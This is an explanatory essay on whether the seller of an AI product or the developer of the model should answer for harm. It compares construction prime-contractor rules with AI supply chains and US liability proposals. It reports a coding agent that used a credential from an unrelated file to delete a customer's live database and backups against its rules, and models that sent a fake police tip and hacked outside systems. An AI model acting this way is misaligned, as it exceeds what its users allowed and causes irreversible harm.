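# Prime contractors and AI products: who should answer for third-party models and tools

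## How a prime contractor answers for subcontractors, and how an AI product is assembled

A prime contractor is the company that signs a contract with a customer and promises a finished result, such as a school, a bridge or a fighter jet. It seldom does all the work itself, and hires other companies, called subcontractors, to do parts of the job, such as laying pipes, pouring concrete or building engines. If the pipes leak, the customer can complain to the prime contractor without knowing who the plumber was. The prime contractor has to fix the pipes and then settle the matter with the plumber.

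Many AI products are now assembled in a similar way. A hospital or bank buys software from one company, but the text on the screen comes from a model that another company trained and a third may have retrained, and the facts may come from a fourth company's database. When such a product causes harm, someone has to decide which company should answer for it. One obvious proposal is to apply the prime contractor's rule, which would make the seller answer for everything in the product. On a building site, though, the prime contractor also has rights to choose subcontractors and to direct, inspect and reject their work. An AI company may or may not have equivalent rights.

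### One contract and one promise

The American Institute of Architects' *AIA Document A201* (2017) is a standard set of conditions for large building jobs in the US. Its publisher, AIA Contract Documents, calls it the "keystone" document of its family of contracts in the *Instructions* for the form. In it, the owner is the customer, the contractor is the prime contractor, and the architect oversees the job on the owner's behalf without being a party to the contract.

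The owner has a contract with the contractor but not with the subcontractors, and even ordinary messages to subcontractors go through the contractor. The contractor promises to carry out the whole job according to the drawings and the specifications, which are written requirements for materials, equipment and workmanship. Under section 3.3.2, the contractor is responsible to the owner for the acts and omissions of its subcontractors, their employees and anyone else who does part of the work on its behalf. However, the contractor is not liable for mistakes in the owner's documents if it has reviewed them as the contract requires.

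A prime contractor answers for companies it was willing to hire, doing work it had the power to direct. It alone decides on construction methods and the order of work, and it coordinates the trades. It also picks the subcontractors, but it must tell the owner whom it proposes for each main part of the job, and the architect then has 14 days to raise a reasonable objection or ask for more time. If the owner rejects a firm that could have done the work, the contract price changes to reflect the difference. Nobody can make the contractor hire a firm it reasonably objects to.

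### How the terms reach the subcontractors

The contractor would be badly exposed if its subcontractors promised it less than it promised the owner. Flow-down clauses, which are terms of the main contract that the prime contractor must repeat in its subcontracts, are meant to prevent this. Under section 5.3 of A201, each subcontractor owes the contractor, for its own part of the job, everything that the contractor owes the owner, including responsibility for safety. Subcontractors normally get the same rights against the contractor that the contractor has against the owner. Where appropriate, they impose the same terms on the firms they hire. The contractor has to show subcontractors the documents that will bind them before anyone signs, and AIA Contract Documents advises subcontractors to insist on reading those documents.

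The US government buys in a similar way, with more paperwork. Its rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), is being rewritten. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all federal agencies have adopted "class deviations", replacement texts that the council in charge of the FAR began posting in 2025. The council proposed a permanent version of the subcontracting rules on September 18, 2026, with no date for a final one. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, therefore work from the replacement texts today.

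*Part 44*, a marked-up comparison of the old and new wording from September 2025, defines a subcontractor broadly as any business that provides goods or services to the prime contractor or to another subcontractor. A company that rents out a language model could meet that definition. A201 uses the word only for firms that work at the site, and the owner relies on the contractor's warranty for protection against bad materials.

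The prime contractor needs the contracting officer's consent for some subcontracts. The officer reviews whether the subcontract suits the risks, but consenting does not mean approving its price or terms. The officer must also refuse consent to any subcontract that would oblige the government to deal directly with the subcontractor, so the prime contractor remains the government's single point of contact. These consent rules do not apply when the government buys commercial products or services through the FAR's simplified route.

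The US Department of Defense also checks how prime contractors manage their subcontracts. Since February 1, 2026, its replacement text, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, has required many prime contractors to run a purchasing system that puts every applicable flow-down clause into every subcontract and monitors the work. If subcontracted work grows past 70 percent of the total cost after the award, the contractor must also tell the government and show that it still adds value. If the department finds serious weaknesses in the purchasing system, the contractor has 45 days from the final finding to correct them or submit an acceptable plan for doing so. Meanwhile, the contracting officer disapproves the system and, where the contract allows it, withholds payments.

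A rule in the Federal Register (2014) clarified that the prime contractor is also responsible for passing the applicable parts of "higher-level" quality standards on to its subcontractors. The government requires these formal quality-management standards, such as those for aerospace manufacturing, when an item is complex or critical.

### Inspection, acceptance, warranty and recourse

Under the American Institute of Architects form, the architect visits the site from time to time but does not have to inspect everything. The architect can order extra tests, reject work that does not match the contract, and ask to see work that has been covered up. If the covered work turns out to be wrong, the contractor pays for uncovering it. The contractor must still deliver conforming work, whatever tests or approvals others have carried out. The architect's approval of a single item does not extend to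 the assembly that contains it, since a good pump may still be wrong for the pipework around it.

Acceptance, the customer's decision that delivered work meets the specification, comes in stages. At "substantial completion" the owner can use the building for its intended purpose, and the warranties normally start. A final inspection and final payment follow. Paying for the building or moving into it does not count as accepting work that fails the specification, and the owner can still claim for such work after final payment.

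The contractor warrants that the materials and equipment are of good quality and that the work conforms to the contract and is free from defects. The warranty excludes damage from misuse, poor maintenance, ordinary wear and, more relevant to AI, alterations the contractor did not make. For one year after substantial completion, the contractor must correct any nonconforming work that the owner reports. The one-year limit applies only to that duty, and other claims for breach of the contract can run longer.

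Federal inspection follows the same sequence. *FAR Overhaul*, the replacement text of Part 46, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of supplies or approves services for the government. Agencies must normally inspect first and reject what does not conform. The DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* put that text into use for defence contracts on February 1, 2026. Government inspectors sometimes visit a subcontractor's plant, but the prime contractor keeps all its responsibilities when they do, under the codified wording of section 46.405 reproduced in CustomsMobile's *46.405 Subcontracts*.

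Two provisions of Part 46 matter for software. For commercial products, agencies rely on the seller's own quality system instead of government inspection and testing before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect during production. For "complex" items, meaning those with qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", the buyer has to establish conformity step by step, through measurements and controls during purchasing, manufacture and assembly. A casting, for example, can have a hidden crack. A language model also has qualities that are not fully visible in the finished product, but the buyer usually has no access to the process that made it.

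The last stage is recourse, the right of a company that has paid for a harm to recover some or all of the money from another that contributed to it. If the wiring is bad, the contractor corrects it at its own cost and claims against the electrician, who made the same promise about the wiring in the subcontract. The contractor can recover only what the subcontract allows and the electrician can pay. Under A201, the owner and contractor also give up claims against each other's subcontractors for fire and similar losses, to the extent that the project's property insurance covers them. If the contractor itself fails and the owner ends the contract for cause, A201 lets the owner take over the subcontracts it wants and deal with those firms directly.

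### The difference between contract and tort

All of this concerns the customer. A person who has no contract with anyone on the job, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling brick, has to rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under tort law, a prime contractor generally does not answer for a subcontractor's negligence.

In US law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable to strangers for that contractor's negligence. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, states this rule in section 409 and covers its exceptions in many other sections. A hiring company is liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing an incompetent contractor or badly directing work over which it has kept control. It also cannot delegate some duties. A shop is still responsible for keeping its premises reasonably safe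 for customers if it hires someone else to maintain them. The same can apply to especially dangerous work, such as blasting. States differ on how far these exceptions go. Separate rules govern product liability, under which the seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless.

Suppose a roofing subcontractor's worker drops the brick. The owner can demand that the prime contractor repair the roof, because the prime contractor promised a sound one. The pedestrian can sue the roofer, but can recover from the prime contractor only by showing that the prime contractor was itself careless or that an exception applies. If the pedestrian sues the owner instead, section 3.18 of A201 requires the prime contractor to reimburse the owner for the claim to the extent that the prime contractor's or a subcontractor's negligence caused the injury. This clause shifts money between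 the companies but gives the pedestrian no claim beyond those tort law already provides.

The rule that a prime contractor is responsible for its subcontractors therefore holds reliably for contracts, but not for injuries to strangers. Applied to AI, the contract rule would help the hospital that bought a faulty product, but would not by itself help a patient injured by it.

### Who makes what in an AI product

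A model developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. An application builder combines models, tools and data into a product and sells it under its own name, which puts it in the prime contractor's position. Each model, tool or data source the builder takes from another company is a component.

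| Company | What it contributes | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained model and its built-in safeguards | A hosted model at any time; an open-weight model only by releasing a new version | What others build with the model and whom it affects |
| Fine-tuner | Further training for a task | The model's behaviour, including its safeguards | Much of the original training; often the finished product |
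| Data or tool supplier | Records, search, calculations | Its own records and software | How the product uses what it supplies |
| Application builder | Instructions to the model, filters, the software that joins the components | Which components the product uses and how they connect | The inside of a hosted model; how suppliers check their work |
| Customer | Staff, settings, client or patient data | How people use the product | The suppliers behind the builder |

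One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and rents them to other firms, but it also sells its own chatbot, for which it is both builder and model developer.

Knowledge is spread as unevenly as control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study with funding from Microsoft, describes developers who know their models' limits and typical failures but not how anyone will use them. The firms that adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically able. Users understand the setting best but may never hear about the failures the developer knew of. The study gives three reasons why warnings do not get passed down the chain: suppliers keep information confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when components are combined.

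*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates that last reason with an invented workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a company database retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service on another firm's servers classifies all of this as a crisis, and a downloaded model then writes a reply suited to a crisis. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. It is hard to say which component was at fault, since the classifier relied on what the database retrieved. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with food to explain the difficulty. You can pick the bad ingredient out of a salad, but in a blended soup you may not be able to tell which ingredient was bad, or whether the problem was the combination.

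They also point out that some products select their components while running. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in steps and picks its own tools, may find and call a service that nobody listed in advance. Under A201, an owner learns the names of the main subcontractors early enough to object, but the buyer of such an agent may have no list to review.

### Hosted and open-weight models

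What a builder can promise depends heavily on how it gets the model. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, and the builder's software sends it text over the internet and gets text back. The supplier can monitor for misuse, fix a fault for every customer at once, change the model or withdraw it. The builder can test the model's output but cannot inspect its internals, and it can stay on one version only as long as the supplier offers it.

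An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. The builder can keep one version for years and study it closely. The builder also takes over running the model, monitoring it and replacing it if a fault comes to light, because the developer cannot recall copies and may not know who has them. The two companies may have no negotiated contract, only a public licence. Neumann and Singh caution that openness helps only so far, because inspectors can examine the weights but the filters, databases and connecting software around them may still be closed.

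Such products are now common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected public documents up to October 2026 and, after filtering, found more than 37,000 links among 4,520 organisations, including investments and partnerships as well as supplies of models. The map omits private deals and is densest around the large model developers, where the search began. One entry from August 2026 concerns IBM Consulting Advantage, IBM's platform for delivering consulting services to clients, which has GPT-5.6 and other OpenAI products built into it. Since September 2025, Microsoft has also offered Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work.

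The map is a small example, since Cen and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.6 to read the documents and extract the links. They then checked 50 randomly chosen links against their sources. Forty-five were right on every point checked, four had inconclusive sources, and one had a wrong status. Builders who cannot see inside a hosted model have to rely on checks like this one, but a sample of 50 is too small to measure rare errors reliably.

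The law firm Loeb & Loeb observes in *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026) that buyers are used to a prime contractor who stands behind the whole deliverable, an arrangement known as "one throat to choke". It warns that this arrangement breaks down for products built on several vendors' AI. A seller may vouch for its own tool but decline to promise that the underlying model complies with the law, and it may disclaim errors in the output of a model it does not control. It may also be unable to pass the customer's limits on data use to the model developer, and the customer's right to audit often does not reach the developer either, which in A201's terms is a failure of flow-down. Because this is advice to buyers about what sellers may ask for, and not a survey of signed contracts, it does not show how often sellers get these terms.

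### A hospital note-writing assistant

In an invented example with all these parts, a hospital buys an assistant that writes up doctors' consultations. The application builder that sells it trained neither of its two models. A hosted model turns the transcript of each visit into a draft note for the medical record. An open-weight model, which a fine-tuner has trained further on thousands of finished summaries, writes the plain-language summary that the patient takes home. A third-party drug database supplies standard doses and interactions. The doctor is supposed to read everything before signing it.

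The hospital has one contract, with the builder. The builder has contracts with the hosted model's developer, the fine-tuner and the database company. The developer of the open-weight model published it under a licence and does not know that the hospital uses it. The patient has no contract with any of the technology companies.

Four things can go wrong:

1. A mistake in the builder's integration. The builder's software cuts off long transcripts, so an allergy that the patient mentions at the end never reaches the hosted model. The note leaves it out. Every component from outside worked as its supplier intended.
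2. A dose invented by the hosted model. The doctor names a drug and gives no dose. The draft note contains a plausible dose anyway, with nothing to mark it as a guess.
3. A safeguard lost in fine-tuning. As released, the open-weight model would not advise a change to a prescription and referred such questions to a clinician. The finished summaries used in fine-tuning state treatment plans outright, and the retrained model no longer holds back. It tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, which no doctor had ordered.
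4. A wrong record from the database. The entry for a drug gives an outdated maximum dose. The assistant copies it faithfully into the note.

If the builder had promised the result as a contractor does under A201, the hospital could bring all four complaints to the builder. The builder would then have nobody to pursue for the cut-off transcript. Whether it could recover anything for the invented dose would depend on the terms the hosted model's developer had been willing to sign. It could turn to the fine-tuner for the lost safeguard, though the fine-tuner may reply that nobody specified that the safeguard had to survive. Of the four, the outdated maximum is most like a bad batch of cement, because the error is in a definite place and someone can compare it with the correct figure.

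Neither the patient who takes the wrong dose nor the doctor who signed the note can tell these cases apart. Finding the cause requires the builder's logs of what each component received and returned. Even complete logs may show more than one cause. The outdated dose could come from the database but reach the patient only because the builder had removed a warning that would have made the doctor check the dose.

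## The view that the seller of the finished product should answer for every part

Supporters of this view would apply the prime contractor's rule to AI unchanged, so that whoever sells the finished product answers for every part, including parts that other companies made. The hospital would not need to find out which component caused its four failures, because the builder would answer for all of them.

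Corporate customers want the seller to answer for every part because they are used to what Loeb & Loeb calls "a single accountable vendor". Model developers also put similar terms in their contracts, though for their own reasons.

### What the builder knows and can do

The company behind the note-writing assistant picked the hosted model, the fine-tuner and the drug database, and the hospital had no say in those choices. The company could have picked others, or designed a product that needed fewer of them.

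The builder also knows what the product is for. A model developer rents the same model to law firms, schools and game studios, and cannot plan for each of them. The builder knows that the product's text goes into medical records, that doctors read it between appointments and that patients take some of it home, so it can add safeguards that would make no sense in a general-purpose model, such as blocking any dose that does not appear in the transcript. If the product still fails its tests, the builder can decline to sell it to hospitals.

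A customer or an injured person can usually find the builder, because its name is on the invoice and probably on the screen. The suppliers' names may not appear anywhere.

Finally, the builder can put a price on the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it serves 400 hospitals and expects wrong notes to cost it $200,000 a year in claims. It can cover them by adding $500 to each hospital's annual bill. If a more accurate model would halve the claims and cost $50,000 more a year, the builder would save money overall by switching. A builder that never pays for wrong notes has much less reason to switch. Before signing with suppliers, the builder can also ask them to share any losses, which a patient cannot do.

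### What model developers ask builders to sign

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement makes the customer, here the builder, "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. If an outsider brings a claim against OpenAI over an application the builder made, the builder has to cover the damages and legal costs. OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but not that the output will be accurate.

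The agreement is now dated January 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The text that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 still makes the customer responsible for everyone who reaches the model through the customer's application (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's wording is narrower. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, the company is "not responsible for Customer's use of or reliance on Beta Services", which are trial versions of its products. Its terms for US government buyers require Anthropic to obey the laws on providing the service and the customer to obey the laws on using it.

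Some builders pass the developer's terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, under which the buyer also accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and acknowledges that it should check any factual statement in the output. This reverses the usual flow-down, because the supplier's terms reach the customer. Three contracts are too few to show how common this is.

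These terms support the seller's responsibility only up to a point, because developers do not apply the principle to themselves when they are the seller. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated November 13) require clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a finished product, to always verify what it tells them and not to rely mainly on it for decisions about a patient. The terms also describe OpenAI's services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". People who use its personal agents, called Dots, are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. OpenAI builds these products, yet it asks the customer to carry much of the responsibility. Under these terms, each company tries to pass responsibility to the next one along.

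OpenAI promises to cover intellectual property infringement claims against its business customers over the model's output, and its May 2025 agreement exempts that promise from the cap that limits most other claims. The promise does not apply if the customer has altered the output or combined it with other companies' products, which many builders do. It still shows that a developer can take responsibility for its output, though the standard terms contain no similar promise for a wrong dose.

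### Officials who look to whoever gave the instruction

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he objected to treating AI agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

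Ferguson also described cases in which companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, but audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. As *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, no statute, rule or court decision backs these remarks. They indicate how the FTC's chair would like to handle the next case.

It is not obvious that Ferguson's remarks refer to the builder, because in the hospital's product the builder writes the standing instructions but the doctor starts each note. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, but argues that the same logic applies to any company whose staff instruct an agent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what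 they build and generate". A creator could be the model developer or the builder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the law has not settled whether the maker of a model or the business using it is to blame. Officials who buy AI for the government came closer to the building-site rule in a draft contract clause of March 2026.

Ferguson's earlier position would relieve some builders of responsibility. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with more than 40 tools, of giving its users the means to deceive. One tool drafted customer reviews, and a business could have posted false ones. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson objected that the complaint did not identify a single published review. He compared the tool to pencils and word processors, which people can also use to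 lie. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the order against Rytr aside in December 2025, and Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block* describes that standard as the agency's current approach.

Rytr sold a finished product under its own name, as the hospital's builder does. Under Ferguson's rule, Rytr did not have to answer for what its users might do, but that rule concerns users who set out to deceive. When a doctor wants an accurate note and gets an invented dose, both the doctor and the builder are in a different position, because nobody told the model to guess.

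Tools don't always follow instructions, either. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a problem with a password-like credential, found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be deleted too. All this took about nine seconds and broke safety rules that PocketOS had given the agent.

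If Cursor had promised the result as a prime contractor does, it would answer to PocketOS for Claude's part in the deletion. But Cursor did not supply the environment where the agent found a credential that could delete live data, or the cloud platform that deleted the data without a second confirmation. The seller of an AI agent would need an exception for access that the customer controls, like the building contractor's exception for mistakes in the owner's documents. Without one, the seller would guarantee its customers' computer systems as well as its own product.

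### Safety depends on where people use a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a model property. They were writing about misuse, not contracts, but their argument supports the claim that the builder is better placed than the model developer to answer for the finished product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message from a colleague about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not available to the model that writes the email. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary work emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in the filters that email providers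 run. They allowed an exception for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful in any context.

The point also applies to honest mistakes. A sentence giving four grams a day as the usual adult maximum for paracetamol is harmless in a pharmacy lecture but could be dangerous in the take-home summary of a patient with severe liver disease. The model developer cannot test for that patient, because it does not know the summary exists. The argument does establish that no test of a model by itself can show that every product built on it will be safe, so someone who knows the setting has to do part of the checking.

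The model's own qualities still matter. A model that invents fewer doses is safer in every hospital that uses it, and only its developer can retrain a hosted model to do so. A model that ignores its instructions, as the one at PocketOS did, is a problem in almost any setting. The builder also does not always know the setting well. The hospital's builder knows a good deal about medical notes, but Rytr could not tell an honest review from a false one any better than a model developer could. With a general writing tool, the user has most of the relevant knowledge. Even where the builder is best placed to prevent a harm, who should pay for it is a separate question.

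Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a longer 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". They held that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks, and that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

### The four hospital failures

The view is easiest to defend for the cut-off transcript. The builder wrote the faulty software, and no supplier could have noticed.

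The invented dose came from the hosted model, but the builder could have caught it with a fairly simple check that compares every number in the note with the transcript. The builder also had clear notice that the output might be wrong, because the developer's terms made the customer responsible for accuracy. It is reasonable to expect a company selling to hospitals to act on that notice.

The builder could have checked for the lost safeguard by repeating its safety tests on the retrained model before using it. A test that a patient's summary says nothing about stopping a blood thinner is easy to write but hard to think of. The fine-tuner knew what was in the training examples, while the builder may have assumed that the original model's safeguard was still in place.

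The builder is harder to blame for the outdated maximum dose. It could have asked how often the database company updates its entries and compared a sample with another source. It could hardly have checked every drug, because it bought the database to avoid that work. If the builder still answers for this failure, it does so because it promised the hospital a correct product, not because it was careless.

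### Parts the builder can neither see nor change

Critics object that this promise makes the builder pay for things outside its control, and the standard terms largely support this objection. The May 2025 agreement forbids customers to reverse-engineer the service, and OpenAI can update the service during the contract. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to choose to leave. Customers can request an independent auditor's report once a year, but the audits cover security, not the accuracy of the output. Suppliers can inspect their customers' use more easily. Anthropic, for example, may keep and review what customers send to and receive from models it designates as "Covered Models".

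Supporters can reply that prime contractors have always guaranteed work they could not fully see. A contractor that installs a sealed pump does not open it to look for a cracked casting, but still has to replace the pump if a crack makes it fail, even if a careful inspection would have missed the crack. On this reasoning, a builder that cannot see inside a model should test it more thoroughly, charge more or choose another one, and should not sell the product to hospitals if it still cannot vouch for the result.

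That is a good answer to the complaint that the builder of an AI product can't see inside the model, but it is less convincing on the complaint that the builder can't change it. A contractor with a leaking roof can order the roofer to redo it, and if the roofer refuses, can hire another firm to build the same roof from the same drawings. The builder of an AI product can report the invented doses to the model's developer, but the standard terms give it no right to a corrected model. It can add more checks around the model or switch to a competitor's, which will have different faults that the builder has to discover from scratch.

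Customers' lawyers seem to accept that this limits what a builder can promise. Loeb & Loeb advises buyers to find out "where accountability actually stops" before they sign. If a buyer cannot get the right to audit a model developer, the firm suggests settling for either the seller's good-faith effort to enforce its own audit rights or copies of any reports the developer makes available.

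## The view that the model developer should answer for the model wherever it is used

If the builder cannot correct a faulty model, the model's developer can. Supporters of this view would make the developer answer for the model's faults in every product built on it, even where the builder could have caught them. The builder would still answer for its own software, and the hospital could complain to the builder first. But the developer would ultimately bear the cost of an invented dose, regardless of its contract with the builder.

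### What only the developer can do

The developer chose the training data and methods, and it has the results of its own tests, including the ones the model failed. The builder of a product on a hosted model sees none of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) starts from this imbalance. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wrote the bill as a template for US states. According to the bill's findings, developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the choices and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, while their contracts push liability onto firms with little ability to test the model. OpenAI's terms, for example, make the builder responsible for all output.

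AI agents probably make the imbalance worse. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU's AI Act, argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model suppliers, those who build systems on the models and those who use the systems. They also doubt that making suppliers disclose more would be enough when so many companies share the work.

A flaw in a model also turns up in every product built on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 builders use the same hosted model and one of its flaws costs each builder's customers $5,000 a year. Catching the flaw would cost each builder $20,000 a year in testing, so even a builder that has to pay for the harm will skip the tests. All 1,000 builders make the same choice, and the flaw does $5 million of damage a year. The developer could remove it for $2 million, and would have good reason to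 if it had to pay the claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes a similar point about liability as an incentive to test models before release.

The developer has some reason to fix the flaw anyway, since unhappy customers may leave. But a builder has no reason to leave over small losses it cannot trace to the model.

Sometimes no builder is involved. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Nobody had sold a product, so a rule about sellers would not have applied.

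### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law can do this by holding liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. That company will pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the claims. In the example above, the total is $5 million if nobody acts, $20 million if every builder tests and $2 million if the developer repairs the model.

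The least-cost avoider can be held responsible without having done anything a court would call careless. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that a court should only decide which side was better placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison, rather than work out the cheapest precaution itself. This version of the test makes knowledge as important as money, which strengthens the case against developers when the relevant knowledge is about the model and weakens it when the relevant knowledge is about hospitals.

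In the hospital's product, the test points to a different company in almost every case.

The builder could have found that the transcript was cut off by testing one long consultation, but the hosted model's developer could not have helped, because the allergy information never reached the model.

The database company is the least-cost avoider for the outdated maximum dose because it can correct one entry for all its customers at once. A developer has the same advantage with a hosted model.

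The fine-tuner could have caught the lost safeguard by repeating the original model's safety tests on the retrained version. The developer of the open-weight model could have tried to build a safeguard that survives retraining, but that would have cost far more and might not have worked. It could easily have warned that retraining can weaken safeguards, though, and if it knew this and did not say so, it should arguably bear part of the loss.

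The invented dose is a harder case. The builder can easily check numbers against the transcript, so for doses alone it is better placed to prevent the error. But a model that fills in a missing dose may also fill in a missing symptom, which a simple comparison of numbers won't catch. Builders of legal and accounting products would need their own checks for the same tendency. The builder seems able to prevent these errors at lower cost than the developer in one hospital, but the developer's cost is probably lower across all the products that use the model.

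In 1972, Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed suggested that in doubtful cases the law should put the cost on whichever side can more cheaply get the other to act. A small builder is unlikely to be able to negotiate with a large developer, whereas the developer can require a dose check in its terms for medical customers. This favours making the developer liable, although it would then have to find out whether thousands of customers were complying.

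The doctor who uses a model could also answer for its errors. An article in Lawfare acknowledges that hardly anyone except developers can detect or repair defects in AI, but says it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor uses a tool fully aware of its error rate. Reading one line of a note takes less work than retraining a model, but it is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds, because a tired reader can easily miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

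The four failures are invented, so they cannot show how often each kind happens. If most of the harm from AI products comes from tendencies of the models themselves, such as failing to follow instructions, the case for developer liability is stronger than the hospital example suggests.

### American proposals

Some US officials think existing law can make developers pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products and prefer existing liability law to new rules. On October 9, 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

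Existing law may not do what these officials want. Eastland reports that courts have set few precedents on who pays for damage by agents or how careful a developer has to be. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on December 2, also finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

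Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). But the law treats all three groups alike, so it does not help a court choose between the developer and the builder.

In Congress, the main push for this view came at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked into outside companies and government websites. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, compared agents to any other product and argued that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" for a reckless design. But according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the bill he was planning would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

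Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy call the bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. Ten days after the hearing, Stanciuc described a test that would be easier for a victim to meet, under which developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. In either form, the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a patient who received the wrong dose.

Other proposals go further. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness. He wanted it to cover both developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to death or serious injury, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would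 make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would nearly reverse the prime contractor's rule. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over them. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission. But a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A prime contractor has no such option, because the owner does not have to pursue the subcontractor first.

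The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make the developer the legal manufacturer of its model but would keep builders liable too. A person harmed by a defective model could collect the whole loss from any company in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would void any clause that makes a builder cover a developer's liability, such as the one in OpenAI's standard agreement. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if those records were missing, a court could infer that they would have supported the injured person's case.

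The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt builders, users and most other companies from liability under the act. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

One patient's overdose would fall far short of the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. However, the bill counts together deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over any twelve months. If the same tendency to invent doses killed one patient in each of 100 hospitals within a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all 100 deaths. A widely used model could reach the threshold more easily than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

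### The European debate

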